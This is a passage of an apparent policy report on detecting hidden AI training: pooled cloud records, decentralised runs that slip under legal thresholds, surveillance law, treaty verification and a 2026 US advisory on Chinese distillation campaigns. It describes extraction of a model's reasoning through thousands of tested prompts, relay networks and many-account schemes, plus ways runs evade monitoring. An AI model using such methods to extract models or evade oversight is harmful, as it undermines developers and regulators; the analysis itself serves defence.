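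Rahman and Tajdari, who built the classifier for chip readings, point out that the method relies on each provider to recognise training on its own machines. They say the method fails if customers can pass training off as other work. That seems a little too strong, because the first stage flags any job that is large enough, even one that looks like a weather simulation. But a list of all large jobs is little more than a list of large customers, and providers would need a good classifier to shorten it. Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate when training is spread over several providers, which is the case that pooling is meant to detect.

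### What a pool would need

Seferis and Fist would let providers exchange the reports directly or send them to a regulator. The industry consortium proposed as an alternative to the 2024 rule could also hold them. The advantage of using a regulator is that no provider would learn who its competitors' customers are.

The reports also have to be comparable. If one provider counts operations at the chips' full speed and another assumes 35 per cent of it, their figures for the same job will differ by a factor of nearly three. Providers must all use the same identification number for the same customer. They could derive it from the customer's tax identification number, which is among the details Egan and Heim would have providers collect.

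Replacing customers' names with numbers gives only limited anonymity, because so few customers rent 10,000 chips at once that people in the industry could often guess who they are.

Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. In a common version, each provider scrambles its customer numbers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so a shared customer ends up with the same code on both lists. Neither provider can unscramble the rest. This doesn't add up the shared customers' compute, but the providers could then report the compute of those customers alone to a central body.

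US competition law may restrict such exchanges, since rivals could use information about customers and orders to divide up the market. Egan and Heim take some hope from a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a warning about a hacker reveals far less about a company's business than the size of its largest orders does. Congress could settle the matter by giving the exchange legal protection, which Egan and Heim also propose. Heim and colleagues expect cloud oversight in general to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only very large providers and customers.

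Seferis and Fist think politics is the main obstacle, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Egan and Heim propose an organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree on standards against money laundering. An agency that already has a suspect's name does not need this coordination, because it can ask each provider about that name, as US investigators do with banks.

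### Whether distributed training defeats monitoring

Training across several sites is not suspicious in itself. Leading developers already do it, for example with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues call a run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, as these developers do, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI still expects developers to build data centres of several gigawatts before they turn to widely separated ones.

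According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The compute used in decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It still concludes that such projects limit the reach of regulation if enforcement depends on large data centres.

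Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more worried. He simulated a well-funded developer that owns many small clusters and connects them over ordinary internet lines. In the simulation, the developer could pass 10^25 FLOP within two years with about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times what the same computation would cost in one place. It could pass 10^26, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, with $3.8 billion. Every cluster would be too small to require registration under any existing or proposed rule.

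These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Rahman took his efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, and applied them to runs with up to 250 times as many. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

His own figures hardly support his further conclusion that the resulting models could be as capable as current frontier models. After he adjusts for the inefficiency of training this way, the $3.8 billion run produces a model about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better algorithms would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but other developers have those algorithms too.

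In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call such fears overstated. They say only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. A government programme for sharing information between cloud providers could catch a customer who splits a run among them. The article adds that anyone who secretly built many small sites would still have to connect them with huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, and the construction would be easy to notice.

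Covenant-72B weakens the point about cables, at least for models of its size. Otherwise the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heim and Pilz are mostly concerned with frontier models and rented chips, where pooled records would be useful. Rahman is concerned with fixed legal thresholds and with chips the developer owns, which cloud providers have no records of. A hidden run could exceed the EU's threshold and still be far behind the leading developers. Missing such a run matters if the law is meant to catch every model above a certain size, but not if it is meant to catch only the most advanced ones.

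Kryś and colleagues find that splitting a training run has become much more feasible, and that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is too slow to keep up. They still expect the companies with the most chips to lead, so they consider export controls on chips worth keeping. Ansari cites Mueller's harsher view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing. Mueller's claim is too strong for present frontier models, which need enormous numbers of specialised chips.

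The growth of reinforcement learning could strengthen the sceptics' case. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Chips don't need to exchange updates as often as in ordinary training, so developers can spread the work more easily. Transformer quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI as saying that researchers do not yet understand this well.

### Finding the chips, the money and the staff

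Rahman considers the existing technical countermeasures insufficient and recommends combining several others. The ratings below are his judgements, because nobody has tested these measures against a hidden run.

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
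| Registration of clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Telecom companies can contribute little in the case shown in the last row, because most internet traffic is encrypted and each site in the simulation needs less bandwidth than an average American household has. A cloud provider can examine one large customer's traffic much more easily than a telecom company can search millions of connections.

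Registration rules so far are based only on a cluster's speed. The strictest proposal, which Scher and colleagues made in 2025 as part of an international agreement, would register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Rahman would add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, because memory determines how large a model each site can hold. He estimates that a developer who stayed under both limits would need about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and that the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP would rise by about half. But at Rahman's assumed price of $25,000 per chip, 16 H100s cost $400,000, so the register would also include many universities and ordinary companies.

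A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But many chips already in use lack the necessary firmware and would stay outside the system until they wore out. *Beyond Training* (2026) also resorts to controlling the chips when inference is spread over many small sites, because together the sites may do as much work as a frontier deployment though each is too small to detect.

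Forensic accountants could look for purchases of hardware for hidden clusters. Rahman estimates that matching the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, a large Meta model, would take about $441 million of such hardware. A private company in a market economy could hardly spend that much without leaving invoices, loan records and customs records, though a government could hide the spending much more easily.

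Hundreds of sites also take many people to set up and maintain, and any of those people might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling, and Rahman wants a parallel scheme for unauthorised training. Once someone has reported one site, inspectors may find evidence there that leads to the others. Rahman advises them to visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some of their machines.

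## Intelligence agencies' access to telecom and cloud companies

Whistleblowing depends on somebody deciding to talk, but intelligence agencies can read people's messages without their knowledge. In the United States and Britain, agencies do much of this through telecom and cloud companies. Some laws let an agency order a company to hand over a person's communications. Others protect companies from lawsuits to encourage them to volunteer information about hackers. None of these laws was written to find AI developers, so each raises the question of whether an agency could lawfully use it that way.

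### Section 702

The main US law on compelled access is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States, without a court order for each person. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes most of the procedure:

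1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It sets rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, it also names the categories of foreign intelligence that the agencies may seek.
2. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year.
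3. The government sends directives to companies, which must then assist.
4. Analysts pick targets and give the companies "selectors", such as a target's email address or telephone number.

Collection takes two forms. In the first, often called PRISM, an internet company such as Google or Microsoft hands over messages sent to or from a selector. In the second, called upstream collection, a telecom company gives the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the cables that carry long-distance internet traffic, and filters pick out messages that match a selector. The U.S. Code forbids agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target.

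Both forms start with a particular person. An agency that already suspects a foreign developer could read the developer's emails and might learn which chips the developer rents, through which intermediary and for what purpose. The agency might also obtain files that the developer keeps in an American cloud, unless the developer has encrypted them with its own key. But the agency could not use Section 702 to search all of a provider's customers for large training runs, because it would have no target to name. The requests that US investigators send to banks about named suspects have the same limit.

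#### Who could be a target

An agency may not target anyone known to be in the United States, or a US person anywhere in the world. FISA counts a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so an agency may not target OpenAI or Meta. It generally could not target a Delaware front company either, unless a foreign government controlled the company. The agency could target the person abroad who directs the front company, but not if the agency's real purpose was to target a particular person inside the United States.

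The collection must also serve to obtain foreign intelligence. FISA's definition includes information about a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to US national security or foreign affairs. Information about a Chinese military laboratory that trains AI models easily qualifies. Information about a private company in Shenzhen probably does too, if its models matter to US security. Information about a French company that failed to notify the European Commission about a large model would hardly qualify. An American company that failed to register in New York is excluded both because it is American and because its failure to register isn't foreign intelligence.

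The certifications may narrow this further. The US government has acknowledged certifications on foreign governments, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The documents are largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any certification covers commercial AI development.

Section 702 is best suited to the export rule of November 2026, which covers foreign-owned companies that use American chips abroad. A US directive may not reach a data centre in Malaysia, but the centre's staff and customers may well use American email. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the law applies to people outside the United States who use US providers' services. Their messages could show who really controls a customer, which bills and chip readings can't establish. Export-control officials would probably still need other evidence, since intelligence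 agencies are reluctant to expose their sources in court.

#### The 2024 widening

In April 2024 Congress extended the list of companies that must obey directives. The list already covered telecom carriers, email and messaging services, and providers of a "remote computing service". This term means offering computer storage or processing to the public, according to testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird. Large cloud providers were therefore probably covered before the extension.

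The amendment added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. The text does not mention data centres, but according to press reports in 2024, the change came about because a data-centre company had persuaded the surveillance court that the old list did not cover it.

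For AI development, the amendment matters most when a developer installs its own chips in leased data center space. The data center's owner supplies the building, power, cooling and racks but does not sell computing. It therefore keeps no record of chip-hours, and an agency that relies on cloud bills would miss the tenant. However, the owner's technicians can reach the machines, and under the amendment the government could order the owner to help collect a foreign tenant's communications.

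The wording could also cover many small firms that repair or maintain equipment. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again and require agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages.

#### Expiry and continued collection

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress first extended it to 30 April, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, and later to 12 June. The House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, in a bill that also banned a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte,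 a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

Collection has continued despite the lapse. The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance. Existing certifications and directives remain valid until they expire, so agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but he wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies refused to comply.

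A company that refused to comply with a directive would have a weak case. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies remain protected from lawsuits while the directives are in effect, and that the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, the court ruled that directives issued under it were still binding.

Section 702 lets agencies target a developer that is foreign, reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to yield foreign intelligence. If Congress does not act by March, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A military laboratory would still qualify, but a private developer that rents chips through a Singapore intermediary might not, unless the government could show that the developer works for the Chinese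 state.

In June, two senior senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

#### Americans in the database

An agency that is not allowed to target Americans still collects their messages when they write to a target. If an engineer in California emails a researcher at a targeted Chinese laboratory, the agency stores the emails, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can later search them for the engineer's name without a warrant. AI researchers often work with colleagues in other countries, so an agency that targeted foreign laboratories would probably collect many such emails.

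Since 2024 the FBI has been barred, with narrow exceptions, from searching the database solely for evidence of a crime, so it could not look up an American developer merely to check for a breach of AI law. A search connected with suspected foreign espionage would be easier to justify.

It is hard to know how well agencies follow these rules. FBI director Kash Patel says that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches comply. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, replies that an unpublished court ruling faulted agencies for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, the compliance rate leaves out some of the searches most likely to break the rules.

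### Bulk collection under British law

Unlike Section 702, Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows intelligence agencies to collect data first and look for suspects afterwards. Under a bulk interception warrant, an agency such as GCHQ can collect large amounts of traffic, mainly to or from people outside the British Isles, and then search it. A bulk acquisition warrant requires telecom operators to hand over communications data on many people, including people in Britain. Communications data show who was in contact with whom, when, from where and for how long, but not what they said. A minister and a senior judge must approve each warrant.

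Every bulk warrant must be necessary for national security, though it may also help fight serious crime or protect the economy. Agencies may examine the material only for purposes listed in the warrant. To search for secret AI development, an agency would first have to persuade the minister and the judge that the development endangers national security. This should be possible for a hostile state's AI programme but much harder for a British start-up, because Britain does not forbid training a model on the basis of size alone.

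The act's definition of a telecommunications operator includes services that store or manage customers' communications, so it probably covers most cloud providers. The government can order an operator to keep communications data for up to a year. It can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to comply with future warrants. This may include removing encryption that the company itself applied. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025, after press reports that it had received such a notice.

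These orders would be less useful for recognising a training run. A chip's power draw and memory activity are not data about a communication, so a cloud provider told to store such readings for an agency could reasonably argue that the act does not require it to.

### What network traffic would show

Bulk collection could find a developer nobody suspects only if AI training looked unusual from outside the data centre. Suppose a developer uploads a training set of 60 terabytes over a week. That is 480 trillion bits, and a week has 604,800 seconds:

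4.8 × 10^14 bits ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 0.8 gigabits per second.

Uploading 60 terabytes in a week takes about as much bandwidth as 160 people continuously watching high-definition video at 5 megabits a second each. This is ordinary traffic for a large data centre, and a hospital backing up its scans or a studio storing its films can produce the same pattern. If 1,000 customers of various data centres upload that much in a week for such reasons and one does so for a secret training run, a search for uploads of that size would flag 1,001 customers to find the one.

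The developer can also make the upload less visible by spreading it over 30 days, which requires less than 0.2 gigabits a second. Some training data need no upload. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models, is already stored in Amazon's cloud, and a customer there can copy it without sending anything over an outside telecom network.

Once the data have arrived, a telecom company sees even less, because the training traffic stays inside the building. If the run is spread over many small sites, as in Rahman's simulation, some traffic goes over outside lines, but too little at each site to stand out. A finished model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a line of 10 gigabits a second can carry out in about 27 minutes. A chatbot that writes a million answers an hour, each of about 1,000 words, sends roughly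 13 megabits of text a second, less than three video streams use. Encryption and addressing add to this, but not enough to make the chatbot stand out.

Traffic records are more useful when an agency already suspects a customer. If a company registered in Singapore rents a large cluster and all its administrators log in from Shenzhen, the agency has a good reason to ask who owns the company. The administrators could hide their location by connecting through a server in a third country, but they would have to do so every time they logged in for months.

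### What companies share voluntarily

Telecom and cloud companies also pass information to agencies without being ordered to. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) founded the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose first members included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AT&T and Verizon. Members and officials warn each other about attacks and plan joint responses. The NSA has run a similar body, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, since 2020. It works mainly with defence contractors and the technology companies that serve them.

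Both bodies exist to defend computer systems, and their work on AI has the same purpose. In January 2025, for example, CISA's collaborative published a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. Through these bodies, the relevant staff at the cloud companies and the agencies already know each other, and an official could easily ask one of the companies to mention any suspicious training run.

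The company would have to be careful about answering, because US law generally forbids companies that serve the public from volunteering customers' records to the government, and customers can sue over an improper disclosure. Companies can share information about hackers more freely under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* describes the act as protecting companies from liability when they voluntarily share cyber threat data with agencies such as CISA and the NSA.

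#### Whether compute use is a cyber threat indicator

The 2015 act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and of measures to defend against threats. Indicators include information needed to identify a security flaw, a way around a security control, a hacker's remote commands to hijacked machines, or the harm an attack has done. A threat must be to the security of a computer system or the information in it, and conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service does not count.

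A customer who rents 10,000 chips, pays for them and trains a model is not attacking anyone, so the customer's compute use is not an indicator. The table applies the definition to other cases. These are interpretations of the act's wording, and some are open to dispute.

| What the company notices | Cyber threat indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer rents enough chips for a frontier training run | No | No system is under threat |
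| A Chinese-owned customer rents chips in breach of the export rule | No | The rental is unlawful, but it is not an attack |
| Someone trains a model through a hijacked account | Yes, for the hijacking | The intruder got past a security control |
| Someone steals a developer's weights | Yes | The thief took information from a protected system |
| A rival trains its model on another model's outputs (distillation) | Doubtful | Breaking consumer terms is not enough, but evading technical blocks might be |
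| An AI agent breaks into another company's servers | Yes | The act does not require the attacker to be human |

Distillation is the most important of the doubtful cases because the US issued an advisory in September 2026 about Chinese developers' use of American models.

The act also limits how agencies can use the information they receive. They may use it for cybersecurity, to prevent death or serious harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including identity fraud, hacking, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Breaches of export controls are not among those crimes. If a provider reported a hijacked account and the report also revealed a Chinese customer it was forbidden to serve, prosecutors would have trouble using the report in an export case.

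Congress could add records of large compute customers to the act. This would also remove the antitrust problem that makes it hard for providers to pool their records, because the act already lets companies exchange indicators without breaking competition law. However, a law meant for reporting hackers would then also be used to report paying customers. Foreign customers might leave, as ITIF feared under the 2024 proposal, and some companies might become more cautious about sharing any information.

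#### Repeated short extensions

The 2015 act expired at the end of September 2025. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, and Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). A stopgap funding law has since extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

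A longer renewal depends on the Senate. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The House text would also define AI in the law, but its AI provisions seem to concern tools for defending networks rather than customers who train models.

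The US Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, in which companies and agencies work together to find and repair software flaws quickly. Industry groups say it relies on the act's legal protection, which is another reason they want the act renewed. Gold Eagle responds to what advanced AI can do to software, but it does not look for the people who train the models.

### Intelligence services in proposals for AI treaties

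The United States can give orders to AT&T and Microsoft but not to Chinese telecom and cloud companies. If the two countries signed a treaty limiting AI development, each would want to know whether the other was complying but would have no power over the other's companies. Two studies of this problem include intelligence services among the possible methods of checking compliance.

#### Twelve ways to check

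Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, look at how states could detect forbidden training runs and forbidden data centres. Their text counts ten methods. The figure at the end counts twelve, because it adds national intelligence services and divides automatic reporting by chips into two kinds. The twelve differ in how much cooperation they need:

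- A state can use satellite images, whistleblowers, intelligence services, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records without the other side's permission.
- It needs permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- Tracking the location of chips, and the two kinds of automatic reporting, require an agreement on how manufacturers build them.

Wasil and colleagues expect intelligence services to find hidden data centres that satellites miss. A developer might put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, but human sources and intercepted communications may still reveal its construction or the movements of its staff. Intelligence services could also check whistleblowers' claims and use spies to obtain data from the other country's electricity grid.

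Wasil and colleagues are less confident about detecting what happens inside a building. The methods that need no permission can reveal large facilities and unusual flows of power, chips or money, but they are weak at detecting violations in software or violations that someone is determined to hide. An intelligence service might therefore find a data centre and still not know whether the model being trained there is forbidden. Wasil and colleagues also warn that intelligence work can be needlessly invasive and infringe another country's sovereignty. Its sources are often classified, which makes it a poor basis for open discussion between governments.

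#### Six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months, and propose six largely independent layers of checks:

1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
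3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence services

In their view, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several layers together would cover each other's weaknesses. The first three layers still need a lot of development, but states already know how to run the last three, so they could use them at fairly short notice.

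The second layer's devices would sit inside the data centre, and both sides would inspect them beforehand, unlike the equipment the NSA uses to collect data from telecom cables. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the building for the devices to see all the traffic between chips. Devices further from the chips, and especially taps on cables outside the building, would see only part of it. None would be much use if the data were encrypted and the inspectors had no key.

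#### What the services could find

Baker and colleagues say that intelligence services could gather evidence on every question a treaty raises: whether a developer trained its models as it declared, whether those models have the required properties, whether a known data centre is doing undeclared work, and whether hidden data centres exist. Intelligence services may succeed without the other side's cooperation, which inspectors need. There is some precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

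The nuclear record is better evidence that intelligence agencies can find hidden sites than that they can judge what happens at known ones. A secret enrichment plant is suspicious in itself, but a data centre has many lawful uses, and a forbidden training run may use the same machines as permitted work. To tell the two apart, an agency would probably need a source among the staff or access to the developer's computers.

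AI development involves many people, which gives a foreign intelligence service more possible sources. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The counts leave out many others who might notice something, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. But a state that meant to cheat could limit the secret to a small group, vet its members and watch them closely. The number of possible sources will also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering and developers need fewer people.

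Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of intelligence work as "unclear", and nobody has tested it against a hidden AI project. They also describe it as more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties to check. They suggest that countries with weak intelligence services rely on stronger ones. Under a treaty between the United States and China, for example, a third country could trust each to watch the other, because both would want to catch violations by the other side.

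Each state also has an interest in accusing the other. A country can't judge an accusation without seeing the evidence, which the accuser may withhold for fear of exposing a source. Satellite images and financial records could partly solve this problem, because governments can publish them more easily than intercepted messages. The accuser could also keep its intelligence secret and use it only to choose a site for inspectors to visit, but the accused state would have to let them in.

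## The 2026 US operation against Chinese developers' use of American models

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accusing six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models. The agencies published detailed charges but few of the records behind them.

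The alleged method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Many developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and this is widely accepted. Copying a rival's model reduces the research and computing a developer needs, so less of the work appears in cloud bills. An agency that counted only chip-hours would therefore underestimate the resulting model's capabilities.

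The company that runs the stronger model is best placed to notice the copying, because it receives the questions and sends back the answers. Cloud providers and telecom companies normally don't see either the questions or the answers.

### The charges

The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. DeepSeek allegedly sought skills such as reasoning, legal work and writing, and Moonshot allegedly sought mathematics and software engineering. The agencies also said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim that Beijing knew of the campaigns,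 not that it ordered them.

The requests allegedly took several routes at once. Some went directly to the AI companies, and others went through cloud providers or through aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place. Many passed through relays, or "transfer stations", which forward customers' requests under their own accounts, hiding who sent them. When an AI company blocked one route, the traffic moved to another.

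Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies told companies to look for:

- use around the clock, without the pauses of a human user
- new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once
- individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company
- groups of accounts that behave in step
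- sudden changes in the details that identify an account

A programmer who leaves an automated coding assistant running overnight could show the first three signs. The fourth is stronger evidence, but an AI company can see it only by comparing accounts.

The agencies recommended that AI companies improve their detection, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they know with other AI companies, cloud platforms and aggregators. The shared information would include network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, so that companies could recognise a campaign whose parts look harmless on their own. US law protects such sharing when it concerns threats to computer systems, but distillation that breaks only a contract may not qualify.

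In an April memo, the White House promised to share information and help companies coordinate. A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found the promised actions underwhelming. The September advisory did give companies information they could use. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies matched the conduct to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as they might in a warning about hackers.

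### Problems with the public evidence

Some of the charges are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The original R1 came out in early 2025, so it can't have been trained on output from either. DeepSeek's later updates to its models may explain the discrepancy, or it may be a mistake.

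The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly, so learning from it requires no secret access. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, then the strongest publicly available Claude model, to train Kimi K3. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had already accused Moonshot of this in July. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable-class or stronger models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Z.AI.

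These problems suggest that the lists of models deserve less trust than the main charge, but they don't refute the charge that the companies used American models on a large scale.

The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' strategy. A large campaign shows that a company made a great effort, but not how much that effort contributed to its finished model's ability. Just Security, another publication on law and security, says the gain from a particular campaign is difficult to measure from outside. Kratsios himself argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

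Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, issued a general denial, calling the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment.

### What Anthropic saw inside its own service

The fullest public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month. It attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. Five are also on the agencies' list, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. StepFun is on the agencies' list but is not among the seven.

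Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic says that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to help train its Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on this either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

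Anthropic's figures also show why these campaigns can be hard to notice. The last column of the table below gives the number of exchanges per account per day.

| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Z.AI, ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
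| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests forwarded in one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts averaged one exchange every 100 seconds, day and night, which a limit on each account would catch. On average, the Xiaomi and Moonshot accounts look like those of people who ask a few questions a day. Because these are averages, some accounts may have been much busier than others, and Moonshot's may have carried other traffic too. No sensible limit on each account would stop someone with 5,000 accounts.

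This is the same difficulty as with a training run spread over several cloud providers, except that here the parts can't be added up under a verified customer number. Anthropic instead looks for irregularities in account records, links the accounts to a relay network and tries to identify the organisation behind them. It also uses classifiers meant to detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities, though its description of them gives no error rates.

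Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can do little to check who was behind an account. Some of its findings are quite specific, though. For example, it says one company tested more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to obtain Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign, which an ordinary customer would have little reason to do.

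#### Other people's conversations

Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude. In many cases, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed Claude's answers back to users who thought they were talking to a Chinese model. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes is probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras. Anthropic also received working passwords to a Russian government database through DeepSeek.

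Anthropic, an American company, thus obtained private material from people who had not chosen to use its service, and examined it to find out who was copying its model. It says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. These conversations could be more useful to an intelligence agency than the evidence of distillation. The people whose names, email addresses and company data went through Claude had no say in this, and most of them probably still don't know about it.

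### What network analysts saw from outside

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, looked for the relays themselves. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* describes the study, published later in September. The researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later grew to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single company could have shut the system down.

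Nearly all of these relays ran one of two openly published programs, which presumably made them easier to recognise. A scan for known software would probably miss a relay that a large developer had written for itself.

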